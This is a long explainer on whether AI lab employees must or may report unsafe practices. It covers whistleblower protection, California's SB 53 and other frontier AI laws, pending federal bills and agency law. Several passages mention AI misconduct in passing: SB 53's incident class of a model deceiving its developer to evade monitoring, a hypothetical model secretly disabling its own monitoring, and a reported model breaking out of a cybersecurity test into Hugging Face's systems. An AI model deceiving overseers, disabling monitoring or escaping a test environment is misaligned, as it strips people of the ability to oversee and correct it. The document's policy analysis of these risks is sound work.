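# Legal duties for AI lab employees to report unsafe practices, and how clear the triggers must be

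## What a duty to report is, and how it differs from whistleblower protection

A duty to report is a legal obligation to pass on certain information, usually to a public authority, with a penalty for staying silent. In many places, for example, a teacher who suspects child abuse must tell the authorities. Whistleblower protection instead obliges the employer not to punish a worker who chooses to report. A worker who stays silent does not violate such a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people, generally employees, who report wrongdoing within an organisation.

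Most of the American debate about employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has concerned whistleblower protection. A duty to report would go further, because a researcher who knew of a dangerous practice and told nobody could face a fine or a more serious penalty.

### Why insiders matter to AI oversight

Outsiders can see little of how these companies test their models or what they do about the results. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave major developers an average score of 31 per cent for transparency about their measures to reduce risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create a model will know enough to identify its risks.

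Their evidence that insiders would make a difference comes from finance. Since 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, even though it has far stronger powers to demand information than any AI regulator. The comparison is limited because a person who reports securities fraud can cite a written rule and may earn a reward, while an AI researcher may have only her own judgement that a system is dangerous.

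Another reason to look to insiders is that, as Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, events now move too fast to wait for governments to act, and objections from staff can restrain a company in the meantime. Some of the relevant insiders are not employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that outside testers do a large share of the serious safety testing and depend on access that the company can withdraw.

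### The OpenAI exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The issue reached a wide public in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described in Vox the papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, she wrote that the agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. That stake was likely to be worth millions of dollars, and it is hard to sell because OpenAI is a private company. Sayidali and colleagues note that employees of such firms often depend on sales that the company organises, which gives it leverage over them that an ordinary salary does not.

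Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He added that he had not known about the provision and should have, according to the statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo, citing documents Vox had obtained, reported that Altman's signature was on some of the provisions and that some employees had only a week to decide. On 23 May, OpenAI promised former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

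Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, had refused to sign, risking equity that TIME put at about $2 million. On 4 June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). The letter argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. It said ordinary whistleblower laws would not help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

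The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, so long as employees protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

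The letter's signatories accepted that concerns should go first to an adequate anonymous channel once one existed. None of the four principles would require an employee to report anything. The signatories asked companies, rather than legislatures, for freedom to speak, so even full agreement would have produced promises and no new law.

### Four legal positions

Suppose a safety tester at an AI company finds, in a routine pre-release evaluation, that a new model can plan and carry out highly damaging cyberattacks once a user bypasses its safeguards. Her managers release the model anyway and publish a testing summary that omits her finding. Bullock and Arnold discuss a similar hypothetical and conclude that it is at least highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. What the tester may or must do next depends on which of four legal positions she is in.

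The tester may be forbidden to report. If she signed a broad nondisclosure agreement when she took the job, her employer can sue her for breaking it. Trade secret law can impose a similar obligation, sometimes with criminal penalties. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes an exception. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". If leaving out the test result was legal, she may have no immunity. A court might still refuse to enforce the nondisclosure agreement on grounds of public policy, but she cannot count on that and may not know it is possible. Sayidali and colleagues cite the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, which found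 that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable.

Without the agreement, and if the test result is not a trade secret, the tester is free to report but has no duty to. Her employer may still be able to dismiss her for reporting. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, as LawAI notes, although state laws and statutes for particular industries protect some of them.

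This may be why several of the best-known warnings of 2026 came from people leaving their jobs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned before he published his criticism. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes it at length.

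Whistleblower protection adds a duty for the employer. The tester still need not report, but if she does, the company must not retaliate. If it fires her anyway, she can sue or complain to a government agency, and she may win compensation or get her job back. The protection is conditional, typically on what she reports and to whom. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers employees who report legal violations to the government or within the company. This leaves a gap for our tester, who cannot name a law that her managers broke. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, fills part of the gap, and a federal bill that would fill more of it was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

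Whistleblower protection also depends on why the employer acted, which the two sides may dispute. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI replied that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express'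 *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public accounts do not settle who is right. Even if the researchers are, a statute like section 1102.5 might not help them, because METR is not a government agency and it is unclear whether anything they passed on concerned a breach of law.

Finally, the law may oblige the tester to report. She must then give the information to whomever the statute names, and the state can punish her if she withholds it. She can't safely obey this duty unless the statute also bars retaliation and overrides her nondisclosure agreement, because the duty does not by itself stop her employer from firing or suing her for reporting. The duty may also help her, since it is harder to accuse an employee of disloyalty when the law required her to report.

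### The parts of a reporting rule

Legislators who want to turn any of this into a working rule have to specify six things: the person bound, the trigger, the recipient, the deadline, the protection and the penalty. An invented rule for the tester shows how they fit together:

> An employee who tests AI models for dangerous abilities must inform the state's AI safety office within 72 hours if she has reasonable cause to believe that her employer has concealed a test result showing a serious danger to the public. No employer may punish her for doing so. An employee who fails to report without good reason may be fined up to $10,000.

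This duty binds an individual, which is uncommon. A survey by Bommasani and colleagues of systems for reporting accidents and other harmful events found that mandatory requirements typically fall on businesses, while users and the public may report but need not. If only the company had to report, the tester could stay silent without being penalized herself. A legislature that binds individuals must decide whether to include contractors, managers, or engineers who never run a safety test but hear about one.

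The trigger is the set of conditions under which the rule applies. It includes an event or danger (the concealed result), a level of severity ("serious danger to the public") and a state of mind ("reasonable cause to believe"). Bommasani and colleagues list defining reportable events as the first challenge for any AI reporting system. The criteria have to be broad enough to catch risks that nobody foresaw. But in other fields, overly broad criteria have threatened to bury useful reports under useless ones, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms.

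A duty to report also raises a constitutional concern because, unlike whistleblower protection, it compels speech. Bommasani and colleagues, writing about disclosure rules for AI developers, note that American courts are more likely to uphold a mandate to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that calls for highly subjective judgements. If the same reasoning applies to employees, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to hand over a test score than a duty to declare a model dangerous.

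Naming who should receive reports makes a whistleblower protection more useful, but a duty to report can't work without it. LawAI recommends a hotline or a designated government office, partly because a secure channel protects trade secrets. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help bad actors reproduce it. More basically, a tester who has a duty to report needs to know what fulfils it, including whether it is enough to tell her manager, who already knows. The 72 hours begin when the trigger is met, so she also has to be able to tell when that happens to know whether she is late.

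The threat of punishment does not guarantee that people will report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. They suggest combining requirements with safe harbours, which guarantee freedom from liability to people who act in stated ways, or with other incentives. One model is aviation, where NASA has no role in policing airlines but collects confidential safety reports for the agency that does.

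### How sure the reporter must be

Small changes in the wording of the state-of-mind part of the trigger have large effects. Legal standards of belief can be roughly ranked, and the lowest is suspicion. The tester has a suspicion if she sees that her result is missing from the published summary and thinks somebody may have removed it on purpose. A higher standard is reasonable cause to believe, the phrase in SB 53. This standard is objective, and it is met if a reasonable person with the same facts could hold the belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. The highest standard is actual knowledge, which the tester would have if she had sat in the meeting where her managers decided to drop the result.

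Good faith belief is hard to place on the ladder because it concerns honesty more than evidence. According to LawAI, an Illinois statute uses this standard to protect any employee who honestly believes that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety.

The tester may well be more certain of some facts than others. She knows what her test produced, has reasonable cause to believe that the model could do serious harm, and may have only a suspicion about her managers' motives. A statute that required her to report when she "knows of a concealed danger" would not make clear which of these facts she had to know.

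If suspicion is enough for whistleblower protection, an employee can report early without risking her job. The same low standard burdens her when it triggers a duty to report, because she then breaks the law by ignoring a hunch, and the prudent course is to report everything. A duty triggered only by actual knowledge is much narrower, but prosecutors will find violations hard to prove, and an employee can avoid the duty by taking care not to find out.

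Under a duty to report based on reasonable cause, a person who never believed there was any danger can still be in breach if a reasonable tester with the same facts would have seen it. The standard may be a sensible compromise, but it is unclear what a reasonable tester would conclude when, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, experts disagree about the probability of severe harm and the science of evaluation is still immature.

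In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government, and they find it unclear whether current law would have protected her. That uncertainty might keep such an employee silent, and the public would lose a warning. If she instead had a duty to report, with an equally unclear trigger, she could be punished for staying silent even though she had no reliable way of knowing that her silence was an offence. American courts can strike down such a law as void for vagueness, and European law has a similar requirement of legality. A duty to report therefore needs a trigger that is clear enough to punish people under but broad enough to cover dangers that AI developers are only beginning to discover, and it is not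 clear that anyone can write one.

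## What AI companies and their staff must report today

As of early December 2026, none of the four main laws on frontier AI (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act) requires individual employees to report dangers to the authorities. In METR's guide to these laws for lab staff, last updated in July 2026, every duty to report an incident falls on a company, and the parts about staff cover their protection from retaliation.

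SB 53 comes closest to suggesting an individual duty. It requires companies to notify certain safety staff of their "rights and responsibilities under this section" (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). But the section does not require these employees to report anything. The state must also set up a channel for reports of serious AI incidents, which developers and members of the public may use, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack. Employees could also use this channel, but they are not required to.

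Such a duty may still exist, because METR's guide does not cover China or the United Kingdom, for example, or laws that predate frontier AI. Some older rules bind individual lab employees in narrow ways. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and several other companies agreed in May 2026 to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Employees who hold security clearances for such work must report certain concerns about one another, such as a colleague's refusal to follow security rules, but the clearance rules do not require them to report that a model is dangerous.

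Another candidate is misprision of felony, a federal crime that carries up to three years in prison. It applies to anyone who knows that a federal felony has taken place, conceals it and does not tell the authorities as soon as possible. American courts require an active step to hide the crime, such as destroying evidence or lying to investigators, so the law does not punish silence alone or create a general duty to report.

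Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, actively concealed a 2016 theft of data on millions of the company's users and drivers. He arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him of misprision and obstruction in 2022, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025.

Misprision also requires a felony, and building a dangerous model is not one. Even if a model hacks into another company's computers, prosecutors would have to show that a person or a company committed a crime. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) suggests that prosecutors might argue that the developer knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct. An engineer who had seen only the model's logs would rarely know whether the developer had done so.

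Some countries go further than the United States. German law punishes people who learn of a plan for certain serious crimes, such as murder, and fail to give a timely warning. But this duty would not cover most of the dangers that worry AI researchers, because they do not begin with a criminal plan.

### What companies must report

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report critical safety incidents. The statute lists four kinds:

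- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run it.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that an AI system carries out by itself.
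- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Deception by a model is the only critical safety incident that a company must report before anyone has been harmed. The tester from the previous section found that a model could carry out highly damaging cyberattacks once a user bypassed its safeguards. Her employer has no critical safety incident to report, because nobody has yet used the model for such an attack and the model has deceived no one.

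Omitting the tester's finding from the testing summary may break SB 53, but only if the attacks could do catastrophic damage. The law requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. It also bans false or misleading statements about such risk.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has its own rules. They differ mainly in how fast a company must report and to whom:

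| Law | Event | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority if the risk is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
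| SB 315 (Illinois), from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General; an appropriate authority if the risk is imminent | Similar to SB 53, according to METR |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
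| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | Each country sets its own |

Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers have the same deadlines as large ones, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote sets fines only for large developers.

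Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems until at least December 2027, so Article 55 matters more to AI labs for now. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models and sets no fixed deadline for reporting, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a Code of Practice that sets several. According to METR, they must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. They must send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Unlike SB 53, the Code also covers the theft of a model's weights when nobody is hurt.

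Many alarming test results fall outside all of these rules. Merken and Scarcella wrote in September 2026 that the United States had no broad requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. California gets some information earlier, because large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. This requirement does not cover risks from models that the public uses.

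### Bills before Congress

Federal law has no equivalent to these state laws yet. One proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers the same four kinds of incident as SB 53, but stolen weights and loss of control would count even if no one is killed or injured. A developer would have to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovery. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

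The bill would also bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on AI developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), which lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targets. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. By 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Her new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict.

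S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would require some companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to report security risks. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September, and it was still before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October, when The Vanguard USA described it in *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. It would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about any acute national security risk. Vincent also reports a seven-day deadline for material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model. The bill would cover suspected security incidents as well as known ones, which is a lower standard of belief than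 the FRONTIER Act's.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require dangers to be reported earlier. Developers would have seven days to report a dangerous capability after discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable capabilities include those that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so the tester's result might well qualify.

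All three bills would put the duty on companies. They will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although their sponsors can reintroduce them.

### How a company's duty reaches its staff

A company can report only what its staff notice and pass on. SB 53 gives the company 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but does not define discovery. Suppose an engineer sees on 1 March that a model has been secretly switching off its own monitoring in a way that SB 53 makes reportable. She tells her team leader a week later, and the head of safety hears about it on 20 March. The report is due by 16 March if the company discovered the incident when the engineer saw it, but by 4 April if the company discovered it when the head of safety heard.

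American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, supports the earlier date. An employer is generally treated as knowing what an employee knows if it is material to her job, and this is surely material to the job of an engineer who monitors models. Other reporting rules settle the point explicitly. Under the federal rules on health data, an organisation has discovered a breach as soon as any member of its workforce other than the culprit knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence.

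The rule for cybersecurity incidents at publicly traded companies is more lenient. Merken and Scarcella explain that such a company must report an incident within four business days after determining that it is material to investors. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision, but the four days start only when someone with authority makes it. The FRONTIER Act's wording would give managers less room to wait, because the 72 hours would begin once the company had the relevant facts, even if nobody had yet classified them.

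If the engineer tells nobody, the company will probably miss its deadline on any of these definitions. If California found out, it could fine the company but not the engineer. The company therefore has a reason to write a reporting duty for employees into contracts and internal policies, and an employee who ignores such a policy risks losing her job. SB 53 indirectly strengthens that reason by requiring large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework.

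SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for safety staff, though here too staff don't have to use it. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. The company must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation.

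### Duties to tell the employer

Even without a company policy, employees have some legal duties to pass information to their employer. The broadest comes from agency law, under which employees are agents of their employer. Section 8.11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* summarises this duty. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not itself law. An employee must make a reasonable effort to give her employer facts that she knows, has reason to know or should know, if she has reason to know that the employer would want them or if they are material to her duties.

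This duty clearly covers a tester who discovers that a model is dangerous. But it exists for the employer's benefit, and the employer can narrow it, for example by having a manager tell the testing team not to report certain results. Employers usually enforce the duty by dismissing the employee or suing for damages, and a company is unlikely to do either over information it didn't want.

Senior managers have a stricter duty under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. In *In re McDonald's* (2023), shareholders sued David Fairhurst, who had run the company's human resources department, for allegedly ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe the company a duty of oversight. They must look for red flags in their own area and either deal with them or report them upwards. They may also have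 to report an especially serious red flag outside their area.

A head of safety who is an officer of an AI company would therefore have to tell the chief executive or the board about strong evidence that a model was out of control. But an officer breaches this duty only if she acts in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring what she has seen. A claim for breach belongs to the company, and shareholders usually have to bring it on the company's behalf. An ordinary tester is not an officer and would not owe this duty.

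European workplace-safety law contains a duty closer to the one this report is about. Article 13 of EU Directive 89/391 requires workers to immediately inform their employer, or colleagues responsible for safety, of any work situation they have reasonable grounds to consider a serious and immediate danger to safety and health. Member states must put this into national law. Britain kept a similar rule after leaving the EU, which matters because Google DeepMind is based in London. The British rule covers any work situation that a person with the employee's training would reasonably consider a serious and immediate danger, and an employee who breaks it can be prosecuted.

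The Directive shows that legislators can oblige ordinary workers to report a danger without listing every possible one. But it is meant to protect people from hazards at work, such as a faulty machine or a chemical leak. A model that might help a stranger attack a power grid next year is hard to describe as an immediate danger in a work situation. Workers also report to their employer under the Directive, as they do under agency law and the Delaware ruling. None of these duties would require the tester to tell anyone else, because her managers already know about her result and have chosen to leave it out.

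### Should companies or individuals carry the burden?

Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that California has put the heaviest responsibility on the wrong people. A company must publish a risk assessment when it releases a model. But if it later discovers a new danger, they say, it need not update the assessment, report the details or act on the danger until harm has occurred. Warning of the danger is then left to a loosely defined group of safety staff, who may lose their careers over it and may depend on charities for legal advice.

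Ganz and Koch overstate the point a little, since a company must report some kinds of deception by a model before any harm occurs and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Their criticism holds for dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet misused. They would rather have the state require more of companies, and they suggest the Office of Emergency Services could set detailed requirements for risk assessments instead of letting the labs write their own.

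They also doubt that the government could make good use of what insiders told it. In a survey of employees at frontier labs by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, and those who did may be more worried than their colleagues. But if the result is even roughly right, many employees would see little point in taking the risk.

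There are still good reasons to rely on insiders. Any list of reportable incidents reflects the dangers legislators foresaw, and a company reporting on itself has a reason to read the list narrowly. An employee who is free to speak can raise a problem that fits no category on the list, and may be the only person able to tell the state that a company's report is false.

That last role is important to the design of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a law that trusts companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. Prescribing detailed rules early could lock in policies that do not work. But the paper also warns that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and a company's own reports are a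 weak basis for checking that company.

Companies are better placed than individuals to carry the main duty to report, because they have the full records and can pay for lawyers, while an employee may have seen only one test. But the present penalties give companies little reason to report something embarrassing. Under SB 53, a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. Raising the fine would be simpler than threatening employees, although it would also give a company more reason to hide an incident it had already failed to report.

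A legal duty on individuals would add to the burden that Ganz and Koch think employees already carry. Legislators could keep the added burden small by requiring an employee to act only if she knew that her employer had missed a deadline for reporting an incident. She would then need to judge whether the company had filed a report, which is easier than judging whether a model endangers the public. But this rule would not require the tester to do anything, because her company had no incident to report under SB 53.

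## Which reports by AI lab staff are protected

Neither the tester nor her company has to report her result, so the state will hear about it only if she chooses to speak. That probably depends on whether the law protects her job. Two California statutes could protect it. SB 53 protects a limited group of employees who report certain dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects all employees, but only when they report lawbreaking.

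### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 protects covered employees of frontier developers through sections 1107 and 1107.1 of the Labor Code. Section 1107, which FindLaw reproduces, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester almost certainly qualifies, because she tests models for abilities that could lead to such an incident.

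It is much harder to say which of her colleagues qualify. LawAI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that the Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes loss of property. (The list that governs company reports covers such access only if someone is hurt.) Anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing such access, so on a broad reading a large share of the company's staff could qualify. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably included, but that a court may have to decide.

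Suppose an engineer who trains models notices that one of them has been disabling its own monitoring, though she was never assigned to assess such behaviour. If "responsible" refers to assigned duties, SB 53 does not protect her when she reports the danger. That reading would also give employers some control over who is protected, since they write the job descriptions.

SB 53 requires a developer to tell all covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent notice at work or in writing every year, and employees must acknowledge the written version. An engineer who has signed an acknowledgment can show it to a court, which may help her establish that she is covered. If she never received a written notice, she may find out whether she is covered only after she has reported a problem and lost her job.

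Neither California statute protects contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period could argue in court that she is really an employee. Outside organisations that evaluate models also have no protection from retaliation.

### Which dangers count

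A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The test is demanding because each part excludes some reports.

Besides the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the definition requires a model to contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
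- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not count a risk, even one this severe, if it comes from lawful activity by the federal government, from information that a person could find elsewhere in much the same form, or from a combination of software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

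The tester's finding may not meet this test. Her model can carry out cyberattacks, but only after a user bypasses its safeguards. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not cover attacks that a human directs, however large. The tester could reply that a user who types one instruction and walks away is not exercising meaningful oversight. The statute does not define "meaningful oversight", so it is hard to predict who would win.

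The amount and type of damage also matter. An attack that destroyed $2 billion of financial records would be catastrophic under the statute's definition, but it might not endanger public health or safety. If it did not, a report about it would be protected only if the company had also broken the law.

LawAI objects to the thresholds because they would exclude a risk of 49 deaths, as well as a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate incidents at different times. Employees would rarely be able to calculate the likely harm from a new kind of risk, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter them from reporting. The belief standard reduces this problem, because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists and keeps her protection if a sensible estimate turns out to be wrong.

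### Where a report can go

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and she doesn't have to go to her managers first.

The statute leaves out several obvious recipients, including the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, and METR, the outside evaluator whose contact with Tomek Korbak was at issue when OpenAI dismissed him. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the statute does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

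It is also unclear what the permitted recipients would do with a report. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has not broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee might therefore risk her career by reporting to an office that can do little in response.

Large frontier developers must run the anonymous internal channel described in the previous section. Every quarter, they must also share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This could help the tester, because her immediate managers could not easily keep her finding from the board.

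An employee can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel on a good faith belief, but the law's ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose a junior tester misreads results, honestly but unreasonably concludes that a model has escaped the company's control, and reports this through the channel. She has used the channel as intended, but LawAI concludes that if the company works out who she is and fires her, she has no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation.

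The company may well be able to identify an anonymous reporter, since few people have access to any particular test result and, as LawAI observes, the statute does not explicitly bar companies from trying. The legislature could fix the mismatch by protecting every good faith report that an employee makes through the channel. There is little reason not to, since such a report stays inside the company and a mistaken one takes only time to check.

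### How an employee proves retaliation

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who was dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that the reason was her sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have almost no way to tell which account is true.

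SB 53 divides the burden of proof in this kind of dispute. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in what happened to her. It need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

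A judge can also order the company to reinstate her while the case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether her dismissal would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. Interim reinstatement matters in the AI industry because a lawsuit could last through several generations of models. If she wins, the court may also make the company pay her lawyers.

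The fines are small, however. LawAI puts the maximum penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, at most 0.002 per cent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. The employee's claim for damages is a greater deterrent.

None of this helps an employee whose report does not qualify. Child safety concerns, for example, would rarely involve a catastrophic risk. An employee dismissed for raising them would normally have to rely on section 1102.5, which divides the burden of proof in the same way but applies only if she reported a breach of law.

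### Reports of lawbreaking

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of federal, state or local law. She may report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. She is protected even if making such reports is part of her job, which helps people whose job is to find problems. Her employer also may not retaliate because it thinks she might report something in the future. The main ban in section 1107.1 includes neither of these last two protections.

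In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that a complaint can be a protected disclosure under section 1102.5 even if the person who receives it already knows about the problem. In that case, a bartender had complained to the owner of a nightclub called Kolla's that he had not paid her for three shifts. A tester who told her managers that they had published a misleading summary would therefore not lose protection merely because they had written it themselves. SB 53 also uses the word "disclosing", so a court would probably read it the same way.

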